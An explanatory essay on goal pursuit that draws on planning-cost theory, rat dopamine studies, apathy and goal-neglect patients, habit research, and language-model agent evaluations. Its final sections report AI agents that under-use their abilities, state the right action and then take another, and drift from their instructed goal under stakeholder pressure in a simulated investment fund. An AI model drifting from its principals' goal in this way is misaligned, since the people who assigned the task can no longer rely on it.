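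To test the theory, Correa and colleagues generated all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places and used thirty of them in an experiment. They analysed results from 806 people, each of whom learned one network by making thirty longer trips with short ones in between. The places were arranged randomly around a circle, so distance on the screen did not show distance in the network. The short trips took people to less familiar places, so that the best subgoals were not simply the places they had visited most. For ten trips, participants then said which place they would visit on the way and, separately, which they would set as a subgoal. They also chose one place they would like to be able to teleport to.

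The planning-cost theory predicted the answers better than the rival theories of what makes a division good, including Solway and colleagues'. On the direct question about subgoals, the planning-cost theory scored 5,183 on a statistic that measures improvement over random guessing, and Solway and colleagues' theory scored 3,930. But a simple rule, which picks the places that lie most often on the shortest routes between other places, scored 5,598.

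People's answers also weakly matched what they had done. When several routes tied for shortest, the one they took was consistent with the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% by chance. The instructions had suggested that subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about how often they use any.

### Whether planning cost rescues the account

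The goal-belief account can solve the problem of Ruth's 2,048 plans if it includes the effort of planning. Ruth wants to pass and would rather not spend an hour deciding what to do next, so she divides the work in a way that makes planning easy. This extends the students' formula by adding the effort of planning to the effort of the work itself. It also explains why people may prefer one way of solving the Tower of Hanoi to another that takes the same number of moves.

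But how much computation planning takes depends on how the agent plans. Correa and colleagues calculated it for several search methods. A subgoal halfway to the destination reduces the computation for an agent that looks one step ahead, then two, then three. The same subgoal increases it for an agent that wanders at random until it arrives, because that agent might otherwise have reached the destination without passing through the halfway point. Two agents could therefore have the same goals and beliefs about the network, yet have different best subgoals. The search method is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. Correa and colleagues couldn't tell which method their participants used, because most planning is invisible.

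People also usually can't choose their subgoals by calculating which are best. Correa and colleagues note that finding the optimal division by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. People presumably use a shortcut, but the simple rule that best fitted their behavior also takes a lot of computation to apply exactly, because it requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places. *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports that neural networks develop subgoal preferences like people's when they learn to travel between connected places. People too might acquire their preferences through practice, without ever considering how much computation planning takes.

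On the predictive reading of goals and beliefs, it hardly matters whether people actually want to reduce their planning, because an observer who assumes they do will predict their subgoals better than one who doesn't. On the realist reading, that wish may not be among the causes of what people do. If it isn't, the observer would have to add a search method or a learned preference to people's goals and beliefs to explain their subgoals.

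### Goals as detailed models

The accounts so far treat the end as something simple, such as being at the post office. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) that this is often wrong. Theorists usually represent an agent's goals by a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Ngo instead proposes goal-models, which are the same kind of thing as a person's model of the world, except that they represent how the person wants the world to be.

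Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, because they score every possible world by a few simple features, such as how much people consume. Goal-models are local but deep. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to score every other cathedral or say what gamble between two of them they would accept. Because the goal has the same form as the architect's beliefs, it makes sense to talk about the distance between them and about reducing it. When the architect compares the building with the ideal and sees that the vault is missing, building the vault becomes a subgoal.

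This helps the goal-belief account, since a detailed enough goal contains many of its own steps. But an agent sometimes has to move away from an ideal before it can reach it. In the shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with three discs, the smallest disc moves to its final peg on the first move, leaves it on the third, and returns only on the seventh. An agent that always reduced the visible difference between the puzzle and its solution would not make the third move.

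Ngo accepts that steering towards a goal works best when the goal is close. A rocket can correct its course towards a target, but a school student who wants to run a major company is so far from that goal that they first have to select a plan. Ngo takes this distinction between selection and control from Abram Demski, and suggests that selection may itself depend on a further kind of control, in which people choose goals and plans that maintain their idea of who they are. One commenter objected that choosing a career is still control in Demski's sense, because the student can try only one. The commenter's clearer example of selection was a dancer who learns six dances and lets her coach pick the best. Another commenter asked where identities come from and what makes one preferable to another. A reply traced them to earlier identities and ultimately to what the brain has rewarded, in which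 case the goal-model would still depend on something like a reward.

A more technical comment concerned programs that already act on a model of a desired outcome. A decision transformer learns to predict how games unfold. Its user then specifies that the player wins, and the program takes the action it predicts for a game with that result. It plays fairly well without any utility function, but it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win, and it can mistake what accompanies success for what causes it. A student making this mistake might buy the calculator that last year's best candidates used and expect to pass as a result. Ngo calls the proposal "fairly inchoate", and it doesn't yet include a way to avoid this mistake.

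Another commenter described goals as layered. Someone wants to see their family, so they decide to go to Chicago, so they book a flight. But difficulty with the booking may also lead them to reconsider the trip. The simple answer leaves this out because it only describes how wanting an end leads to wanting the means. Karl, for example, may have stopped wanting to pass when he tried to divide up the syllabus and couldn't find a first topic he could face.

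## Evidence from people and animals whose goals and efforts come apart

We can't tell from watching Karl whether he came to want a pass less or to mind the work more. Researchers have more evidence when they can test what people or animals want separately from how hard they work for it. They look for dissociations like H.M.'s, in which damage or a drug impairs one capacity and spares another.

Defenders of the goal-belief account can reply to any such case that someone who wants a thing as much as ever but works less for it either finds the work more burdensome or expects less from it. Some experiments provide the separate evidence about burdens and beliefs that defenders need to support this reply.

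### Rats that eat but won't work

The neuroscientist John Salamone and his colleagues let rats either press a lever five times for a pellet of food they liked or eat plain laboratory chow that was always available. Trained rats got most of their food by pressing. The experimenters then depleted dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, in a region called the nucleus accumbens. *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine and the Rate of Operant Lever Pressing* (Salamone, 1998) reports that the rats then pressed much less and ate much more chow.

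Rats with disrupted dopamine had not lost their appetite. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) describes tests in which both foods were free. Rats on low doses of drugs that interfere with dopamine ate as much as before and preferred the same food. By contrast, rats that had eaten beforehand pressed the lever less and also ate less chow. Rats with depleted dopamine could still press the lever, and on days when there was no chow in the chamber, they pressed it nearly as much as untreated rats.

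Salamone's group found the same pattern in a T-shaped maze. One arm held four pellets behind a barrier 44 centimetres high, and the other held two pellets in the open. Suppose each pellet adds 1 to an arm's value for a rat, and having to climb subtracts 1. The table shows what each arm would be worth if losing dopamine made climbing subtract 3 instead.

| What the two arms hold | Climbing costs 1 | Climbing costs 3 | What treated animals did |
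|---|---|---|---|
| Four behind a barrier, two in the open | **3** or 2 | 1 or **2** | Shifted to the two pellets |
| Four in the open, two in the open | **4** or 2 | **4** or 2 | Took the four |
| Four behind a barrier, none in the other arm | **3** or 0 | **1** or 0 | Climbed |
| Four behind a barrier, two behind a barrier | **3** or 1 | **1** or −1 | Chose as before (in mice) |

Greater weight on effort would explain all four results, but so would a lower value for the reward. If each pellet were worth only a third as much and the effort of climbing still counted as 1, the rats would make the same choices. The feeding tests distinguish the two explanations in rats, and they favour greater weight on effort.

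Another experiment supports this. Rats had to press 1, 4, 16 or 64 times for each pellet. Losing dopamine didn't affect their pressing when one press was enough, but reduced it more the more presses a pellet required. Feeding rats beforehand cut their pressing by about 50–60% at every requirement, including one press. The experiment also counts against the idea that the rats simply couldn't resist free chow, since those that had lost dopamine pressed less for pellets requiring many presses even when there was no chow.

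Defenders of the goal-belief account can therefore say that these rats have the same goal, but that effort now counts more heavily against acting on it. Salamone and colleagues object to treating work as a small part of a reward's value, and think the brain regulates it separately. Someone who thinks effort is separate from goals and beliefs would say that the rats, whose intentions and skill seem unchanged, have lost some of their capacity to mobilise it.

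Drugs that block dopamine changed rats' choices about physical effort but not about mental effort, so the results on physical effort may not extend to Karl's statistics papers. *Putting desire on a budget* describes an experiment in which mice with raised dopamine could press for sweet food or eat free chow. They pressed in longer bouts and kept going when each reward required more presses, but the proportion of sweet food in their diet stayed the same. The paper presents this as support for Salamone's view that dopamine affects sensitivity to the effort of responding, not preference. But if raised dopamine simply made the effort of pressing matter less, we would expect the mice to replace some of the chow with sweet food.

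### Patients who grip harder on request but not for money

Some people with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do very little unless someone prompts them. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit. In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Schmidt and colleagues suspected that these patients had lost the process that turns an expected reward into activity.

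They compared 13 such patients with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication for it. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip with whatever force the experimenters asked for. In another, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and so indicates emotional arousal.

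The two groups responded similarly to instructions and had similar skin responses to the money. But the patients with auto-activation deficit, unlike those with Parkinson's, did not adjust their grip to the amount at stake. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards, so these patients have the goal and the strength but lack the link between them. Bratman's followers might add that the prospect of money no longer leads these patients to form an intention, while a request still does.

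In healthy people this link can work without awareness. Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues found in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (2007) that people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they couldn't report how much was at stake. Any belief about the money that explains their effort is therefore one they can't state.

Damage nearby can have a different effect. *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism* (Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues, 2017) describes people with movement problems caused by the drug methcathinone, which had damaged parts of their basal ganglia and a connected region. The patients decided whether various rewards were worth various amounts of effort. They were less sensitive than normal to the size of the reward but normally sensitive to the effort required, so the value term in the students' formula seems to have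 changed. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes one profoundly apathetic patient who was also insensitive to rewards until treated with dopamine-boosting drugs.

Sinhababu listed depression as an exception to the goal-belief account. In *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, depressed patients didn't grip harder when they could win more money, but they felt as if they had. They did grip harder when the experimenters aroused pleasant or unpleasant emotions in them. These results fit a failure to turn effort into force better than a decision to make less effort, because someone who had decided that the money wasn't worth much effort would have no reason to feel that they had tried harder for it. However, feelings of effort may be an unreliable guide to what people chose to do.

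Even producing force may involve more than one process. *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system* separates the "directing" effect of motivation, which sets the goal, from its "energizing" effect, which sets how vigorously someone acts. In the study, brain activity before a squeeze predicted its peak force but not how soon it began.

### People who can state a rule but ignore it

The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described patients with frontal lobe damage who had to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not move. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) call this goal neglect, which means disregarding a task requirement despite having understood and remembered it. They also found it in some healthy people, especially when a task was new, had several requirements and gave little feedback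 about mistakes.

An earlier report on the same task, Duncan and Baddeley's *The central executive component of working memory*, describes the procedure. On each trial, participants saw 13 pairs of letters or numbers, one pair every 0.4 seconds, with the two items in each pair side by side. They had to read out only the letters on the side they were watching. Near the end, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus sign meant the left.

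Of 90 adults, 15 ignored the sign in all of the first 12 trials, and 14 of those stayed on the side where they had started. Yet all 15 stated the rule correctly both before and after the task, and papers reading PLUS and MINUS lay on the appropriate sides of the table throughout. Seven of the 15 began to follow the rule when they were reminded of it. In a group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, everyone who had failed was following the rule by the end, after the experimenter began pointing out each mistake. Of seven patients with damage mainly to the frontal lobes, five ignored the sign in the first 12 trials.

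These people could follow the rule, so they did not simply lack ability. The rule also doesn't seem to have been too much trouble to follow when it applied. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, cite earlier work in which people neglected a rule more often when the instructions had included more rules, even if they knew they wouldn't need the others. The extra rules added no work on a given trial.

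In their own experiment, 88 people learned two sets of five rules for responding to pictures and shapes. They couldn't start until they had answered questions about every rule correctly. The experimenters counted a rule as neglected if the participant got less than a quarter of its trials right, which happened in 28% of cases. In 65% of those cases the participant still recalled the rule correctly at the end, so in about 18% of all cases people neglected a rule they could state. How well people used the rules correlated at 0.57 with their score on a test of reasoning about new problems, compared with 0.38 for the number of digits they could repeat. The correlation with reasoning was still 0.57 when the experimenters left out the rules that people had forgotten.

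Each of the four positions offers some explanation of this. Duncan and Baddeley themselves propose that instructions suggest possible goals, the mind selects among them by importance, and the goal of obeying the sign is not selected. But the participants presumably wanted to do the task properly and knew that this required obeying the sign. If wanting an end and knowing the means were enough for wanting the means, they would already have had that goal. They resemble Smith's John in this respect.

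Someone who thinks pursuit requires intentions would say the participants had a plan that failed to guide them when the time came. Sripada might say they didn't perform the control action that would have moved their attention to the other side. On the view that know-how differs from belief, they knew the rule only as a fact. Duncan and colleagues suggest that people have to turn instructions into a mental program before the instructions can control what they do, much as ACT-R turns facts into rules. Once people had followed the sign correctly, they very rarely went back to ignoring it, which fits this idea especially well.

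### Rats that press for food they don't want

The test that distinguishes habit from deliberation by making a reward less desirable comes from 1981 work by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, the experimenter first trains a rat to press a lever for pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

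A rat that presses less must know that pressing produces those pellets and take into account how much it wants them now. The test therefore checks for both a belief and a goal. Rats with moderate training pass it, but Dickinson and his colleagues found that rats with much more training fail. Psychologists say that the sight of the lever and chamber triggers the overtrained rats' response directly. A practised response may no longer depend on the outcome the rat first learned it for, much as Ruth's rule for dividing probabilities bypasses the formula.

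Such habits are much harder to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that participants who had practised pressing keys for snacks for three days were more likely to keep pressing for a snack they were tired of than those who had practised for one day. The study had only 31 participants. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer practice makes people less flexible, and failed every time, including in two attempts that repeated Tricomi's experiment.

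In another, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they would get no more shocks there. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had become pointless. Thirty-three trials is little practice compared with years of brushing one's teeth, but limited practice can't explain the failure to repeat Tricomi's result with her own procedure.

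De Wit and colleagues also point out that people may fail the devaluation test either because they have strong habits or because they are poor at adjusting their actions to their goals. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder do worse on such tests, and researchers had often attributed this to strong habits. Since practice had so little effect in these experiments, de Wit and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

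Researchers have since had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on participants' phones. Those who trained for longer did become less sensitive to a drop in the value of their rewards, but the most engaged players, who got the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stop when the reward lost its value. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses in about an hour. The experimenters had to exclude around half the participants in one version and 30% in another, and nobody has yet checked whether the task identifies the same people as other tests of habit.

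Ruth may also keep studying out of habit, which requires neither a stable desire nor a commitment. After six weeks, sitting down at her desk after dinner may be enough to get her to open her books. Cancelling the exam would apply Adams and Dickinson's test to her. If she still studies statistics the following evening and has no other use for it, she isn't studying in order to pass.

### People who hold on to a goal for too long

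The psychologist Eleanor Holton and her colleagues studied people who kept pursuing a goal after it had stopped being the best one (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024, *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*). Participants filled a fishing net with octopus, crab or fish and earned a reward only when it was full. On every turn they saw how much of each was on offer. The net could hold only one kind at a time, so anyone who switched had to empty it and start again.

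Suppose the net holds 20 animals and already contains 12 octopuses. The offer drops to one octopus per turn, while crab is offered at four per turn. If the offers stay the same, finishing with octopus takes eight more turns. Throwing away the octopuses and filling the net with crab takes five, so the participant should switch. In the real task the offers drifted and sometimes jumped, so the experimenters compared people with a computer model that simulated many possible futures and chose whatever would fill the net fastest on average.

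The 30 participants stuck with their current catch for longer than the model did, and they became more reluctant to switch as the net filled. They also became less sensitive to better offers elsewhere and, to a lesser extent, to a collapse in their own offer.

Holton and colleagues traced this to attention. Between turns, pictures of the three kinds of seafood flashed up and participants had to say where each had appeared. They were faster and more accurate at locating the kind they were collecting, although they knew that this had no effect on the offers. Participants with a stronger bias also tended to persist for too long (correlation 0.50). The longer they had pursued a goal, the better they located its picture, but they got no worse at locating the others.

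Among 23 patients with damage in various parts of the brain, the five with damage to a particular part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, were less inclined to persist for too long. They filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people of the same age, and their choices were no more random. Five patients is very few, but scans of the healthy participants had independently implicated the same region, where activity rose with progress towards the goal even between decisions.

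Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people's reluctance to waste what they have already invested can't fully explain why they stick with goals. They cite an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children chose between two goals before learning what each would require. The participants tended to keep their choice after they found out, even though they had invested nothing in it.

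The review suggests that stubbornness could be useful in three ways. It could save thought and protect decisions from passing temptations, two advantages that philosophers had already claimed for intentions. Third, a goal gives people something to aim at when their real reasons are too vague to guide them. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that a footballer may play for company and exercise, but tries to score during the match.

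People can be stubborn about a goal but flexible about the means. Someone who has decided to make lasagne but finds no lasagne sheets in the shop may drive to another shop, even though cooking a curry would be easier. This is close to what Bratman meant by an intention. The review also makes this connection, and notes that it takes more evidence to reopen an intention than to form one. Morton and Paul's evidential threshold works similarly for beliefs about success.

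However, persistence isn't always a sign of strong motivation. The review describes an experiment in which people who scored highly on apathy failed to stop a sequence of actions in time. An apathetic student could therefore look determined for a while.

### Whether only a cost or a belief has changed

The table gives each position's most natural account of what has changed in the five main cases. A dash means that the position has no explanation of its own.

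| Case | Goals and beliefs | Intentions | Effort as control | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats with less dopamine | Cost of effort | – | Capacity to mobilise effort | – |
| Patients who don't grip for money | Value of money | Reward no longer prompts an intention | Link from reward to exertion | – |
| People who neglect a rule | Belief is there but inactive | Plan doesn't guide action | No control action at the sign | Rule is still only a fact |
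| Overtrained rats | Nothing, because the pressing has no goal | – | Failure to stop a habit | Response no longer depends on its outcome |
| People who overfill a poor net | Value of the chosen goal, or beliefs about the others | Commitment resists reconsideration | Attention stays on the goal | – |

The goal-belief reply works best for the rats with less dopamine. The feeding tests show that they still want the pellets, and the days without chow show that they still know how to get them. The remaining explanation is that effort deters them more, which also explains why they did worst when each pellet took the most presses. It is harder to establish whether this is a dislike of effort, and so a kind of desire, because rats can't say how pressing feels. The reply also explains Chong's patients well, since they weighed effort normally and seem to have cared less about the reward.

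A higher cost of effort explains Schmidt's patients less well, because it should weaken their grip but still let it increase with the money offered. Suppose a person's winnings are the stake multiplied by the force, and the cost is half the square of the force. The force that maximizes winnings minus cost is then equal to the stake, so it is 10 for a stake of 10 and 20 for a stake of 20. If the cost triples, these forces fall to about 3.3 and 6.7, but the larger stake still calls for twice the force. Stroke patients in *To engage or not engage* behaved roughly like this. Their grip was weaker than that of healthy people, but it increased with the reward by a similar amount.

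A defender could more plausibly say that Schmidt's patients no longer want the money. Their skin responded to it, but people can find something arousing without wanting it. Researchers could test this by adapting Salamone's test with rats and offering the patients a choice between a large sum and a small one for no work. If they reliably took the large sum but still didn't squeeze for it, neither its value to them nor the effort of squeezing could easily explain their behaviour.

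Goal neglect is a more serious problem, because the experimenters checked directly and found that participants still held the belief. The defender has to distinguish a belief that someone merely has from one that is active when it matters. The distinction is sensible, but an observer who knew only what the participants wanted and believed would have predicted that all 90 would obey the sign. To predict better, the observer would also need to know how many other rules the participants had heard and how good they were at solving new problems.

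A defender can say that the account, like the Law of Desire, covers only intentional actions, and that habits like those of the overtrained rats aren't intentional. This avoids a counterexample, but an observer then has to find out whether a behavior is a habit before explaining it by a goal. Habits are hard to produce in people in the laboratory, so this restriction may exclude less of what people do than of what rats do.

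The results of the fishing task can't be explained just by saying that people place extra value on whatever they have chosen. Suppose finishing the octopus is worth 10, switching to crab is worth 8, and the chosen goal gets a bonus of 5. Switching is then worthwhile only if crab rises by more than 7 or octopus falls by more than 7. The bonus should therefore make people equally slow to respond to good news about crab and bad news about octopus, but participants responded less to the good news, and this difference grew. A defender of the reply can say that participants took in less about the crab, so their beliefs about it were poor. But the offers were on the screen, and participants failed to use that information because they had already chosen octopus.

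## Evidence from language-model agents

In the fishing task, the experimenters knew which offers were on the screen but had to infer how much people wanted each catch. Researchers can start by giving a language-model agent a goal in words. A language model is a program trained to predict text, and it becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions it writes and feeds the results back to it. Researchers can also test each ability a task needs separately, run the same agent many times from the same starting point, and edit the record of what it has done so far.

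They can also change how much work the agent does without changing its instructions. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic offer a setting for how much a model reasons in writing before it answers or acts. For Karl, the equivalent would be a dial that made him think longer about each exam question without changing his wish to pass.

An agent can be instructed to do something without having that as its goal. For example, an agent told to build the tallest possible tower might be more disposed to finish quickly than to build a tall tower. Researchers therefore have to measure how far the agent's behaviour serves the instructed goal, and two ways of measuring this can give different results for the same agent.

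### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The score is the average, over the agent's actions, of

ln *P*(action | goal) − ln *P*(action | chance)

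The first probability comes from an imaginary agent that pursues the goal with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The observer uses whichever degree of competence predicts the real agent best.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction comes from modelling it as a cheese-seeker that chooses correctly 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probabilities this model assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, though MacDermott and colleagues note that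 a minus sign could distinguish avoiding from seeking.

This measure can't separate ability from effort. For example, two mice might each reach the cheese 80% of the time. One has a weak sense of smell and always heads for where the cheese seems to be. The other smells it perfectly but wanders off a fifth of the time. An observer who records only where the cheese was and where each mouse went will give both a score of 0.19.

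The score also depends on what the observer allows the goal to be about. If it can be about the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same circumstances gets the highest possible score, much like the agent in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. The observer has to measure goal-directedness towards something the text affects, such as the height of a tower.

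### How much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures mostly reflect how capable an agent is. They compare what an agent achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (achieved − random) / (attainable − random)

Each term is an average result. "Random" is what an agent would get by choosing actions at random, and "attainable" is what it would get by using its abilities fully. Suppose an agent would build a 14 cm tower by choosing at random, could build an 18 cm tower, and actually builds a 17 cm tower. Its score is (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75. A less capable agent that could build only a 16 cm tower scores 1 if it builds one that high. This score measures capability-conditioned goal-directedness, and it would be higher for the mouse with the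 weak sense of smell than for the mouse that wanders off.

To find out what is attainable, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. Their agents worked with three to five simulated blocks, between 5 and 10 cm high. An agent could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions explained that repeated measurements would help, and they help a lot when blocks are similar in height. With one reading each, an agent would put a 9 cm block and a 9.5 cm block in the wrong order about 35% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each would cut this to about 13%.

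In one task, the agent had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues separately recorded its errors when it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then added samples of these errors to the true block heights in the tower task and calculated which two blocks the agent would have picked. They ran this simulation ten thousand times to find the height the agent could attain. In other tasks, the goal was two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the agent also had to build the towers, while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with an excerpt from Wikipedia.

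Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build.

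The length of the models' input text didn't explain these results. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property. In another test, the agent had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a certain height, and the agent could rebuild it or give up. The ranking on this test was similar, except for the Gemini models.

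Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its measuring ability would have allowed.

### Brevity as a competing goal

A defender of the goal-belief account could reply that these agents had another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which could conflict with measuring every block ten times. Each measurement would then carry a penalty in the students' formula.

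This could even explain why the agents measured less in the larger task. Every reading slightly improves an agent's report of a block's height, but when the agent has to build a tower from two of three blocks, another reading helps only if it changes which block the agent leaves out. When the blocks are 9.5, 9 and 5 cm high, one reading of each is nearly always enough. Everitt and colleagues answer that most models built worse towers than they could have, so the models hadn't measured enough. But an agent that weighed height against brevity would also accept a somewhat worse tower.

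Salamone's experiments with rats suggest a way to test this. Researchers could let the agent request twenty readings with a single short command. If it then built the best tower, the length of the work had probably deterred it before. If it requested twenty readings but used only the first to pick its blocks, the length of the work would be a poor explanation for its choice.

The reasoning-effort setting complicates the measure because it can change both what an agent achieves and what it could achieve. Suppose that on a low setting an agent's abilities would allow a 16 cm tower, and it builds one. On a high setting, they would allow an 18 cm tower, but it builds one of 17 cm. The agent does more work and builds a taller tower on the high setting, but its score falls from 1 to 0.75. If researchers tested its separate abilities on the high setting and the tower task on the low one, it would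 score (16 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.5. The score therefore measures how much of its ability an agent brings to the goal, not how much work it does, and researchers have to decide whether the ability to reason for longer counts.

### Stating the right action and taking another

Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about measurements suggests that a model can state what it ought to do without doing it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Gemma 2, a family of fairly small models from Google. The agent had to choose between buttons that gave different average rewards, and could learn which was best only by pressing them. A standard method is to add a bonus to each button's average reward so far and press the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons the agent has tried less often, so a button with an average of 0.4 and a bonus of 0.5 beats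 a more familiar one with an average of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.1.

Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the totals and act on them. The model correctly calculated which button to press 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

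This differs from Karl's failure in the exam, because Karl never recognised that his formula applied. The model applied the method correctly but then did not act on the result, much like the people with goal neglect who could state the rule they were ignoring. An observer who relied on the goal in the model's instructions and the right answer in its own text would usually have been wrong about which button it would press.

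The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, had a different problem. When one button appeared many times in its record, it chose that button 96% of the time, even if the button gave low rewards. The largest model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this copying comes from training models to predict text, since repeating what came before is often a good prediction.

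The experimenters then trained the two smaller models with rewards for good choices. After training, the smallest model tried more of the buttons and copied less. Doubling the amount of text it could write before each choice brought it up to the level of a trained model more than four times its size. Training resembles practice, and writing more before choosing resembles effort. Neither gave the model a new instruction, so a description of this agent needs at least one of them in addition to its goal and stated beliefs. The largest model came close to the standard method's results when the experimenters had it try every button once at the start, which suggests that it was much better at using information than at seeking it.

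### Carrying out a plan over many steps

An agent that can do each step correctly may not keep doing so over many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first three words stood for 37, −12 and 50, the correct totals would be 37, 25 and 75.

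If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the result, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. It can therefore complete about ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps half the time, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Since a gain of less than one percentage point lets the model complete ten times as many steps, agents can differ greatly in how long they last without differing in how committed they are.

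In practice, accuracy didn't stay constant. Nearly all the models Sinha and colleagues tested got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best model that answered without reasoning first gave the right total less than half the time. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' records of their earlier answers. When those answers were all correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less vulnerable.

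Sinha and colleagues explain the models' decline by the fact that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to contain another. The decline looks like discouragement, and Karl might also do worse after a run of bad marks. But this explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything about its chances, whereas a person who loses heart has usually drawn a conclusion about theirs. Morton and Paul's evidential threshold would protect that person by slowing the inference.

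Earlier errors no longer lowered accuracy when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. At turn 100, these models were as accurate with a record full of errors as with a perfect one. Training with rewards may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and hiding earlier turns from models that didn't reason improved their accuracy too.

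Reasoning also let models do far more in a single response. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, couldn't reliably add four numbers at once, while R1, the version that reasons, could add more than a hundred. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These leading scores from 2025 are now out of date, but the DeepSeek comparison still matters because both models had the same goal, the same plan and all the facts they needed. None of these can explain why R1 could add so many more numbers.

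### Keeping a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied "goal drift", an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. They put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told some agents to maximise profits and others to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, and no investment served both goals. Over 30 rounds of trading, the agents received news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders, all favouring the other goal. None of these messages told an agent to change its goal.

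The drift score measured how far the share of an agent's money in suitable investments fell when the agent was under pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift was much lower when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions. With these added instructions, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

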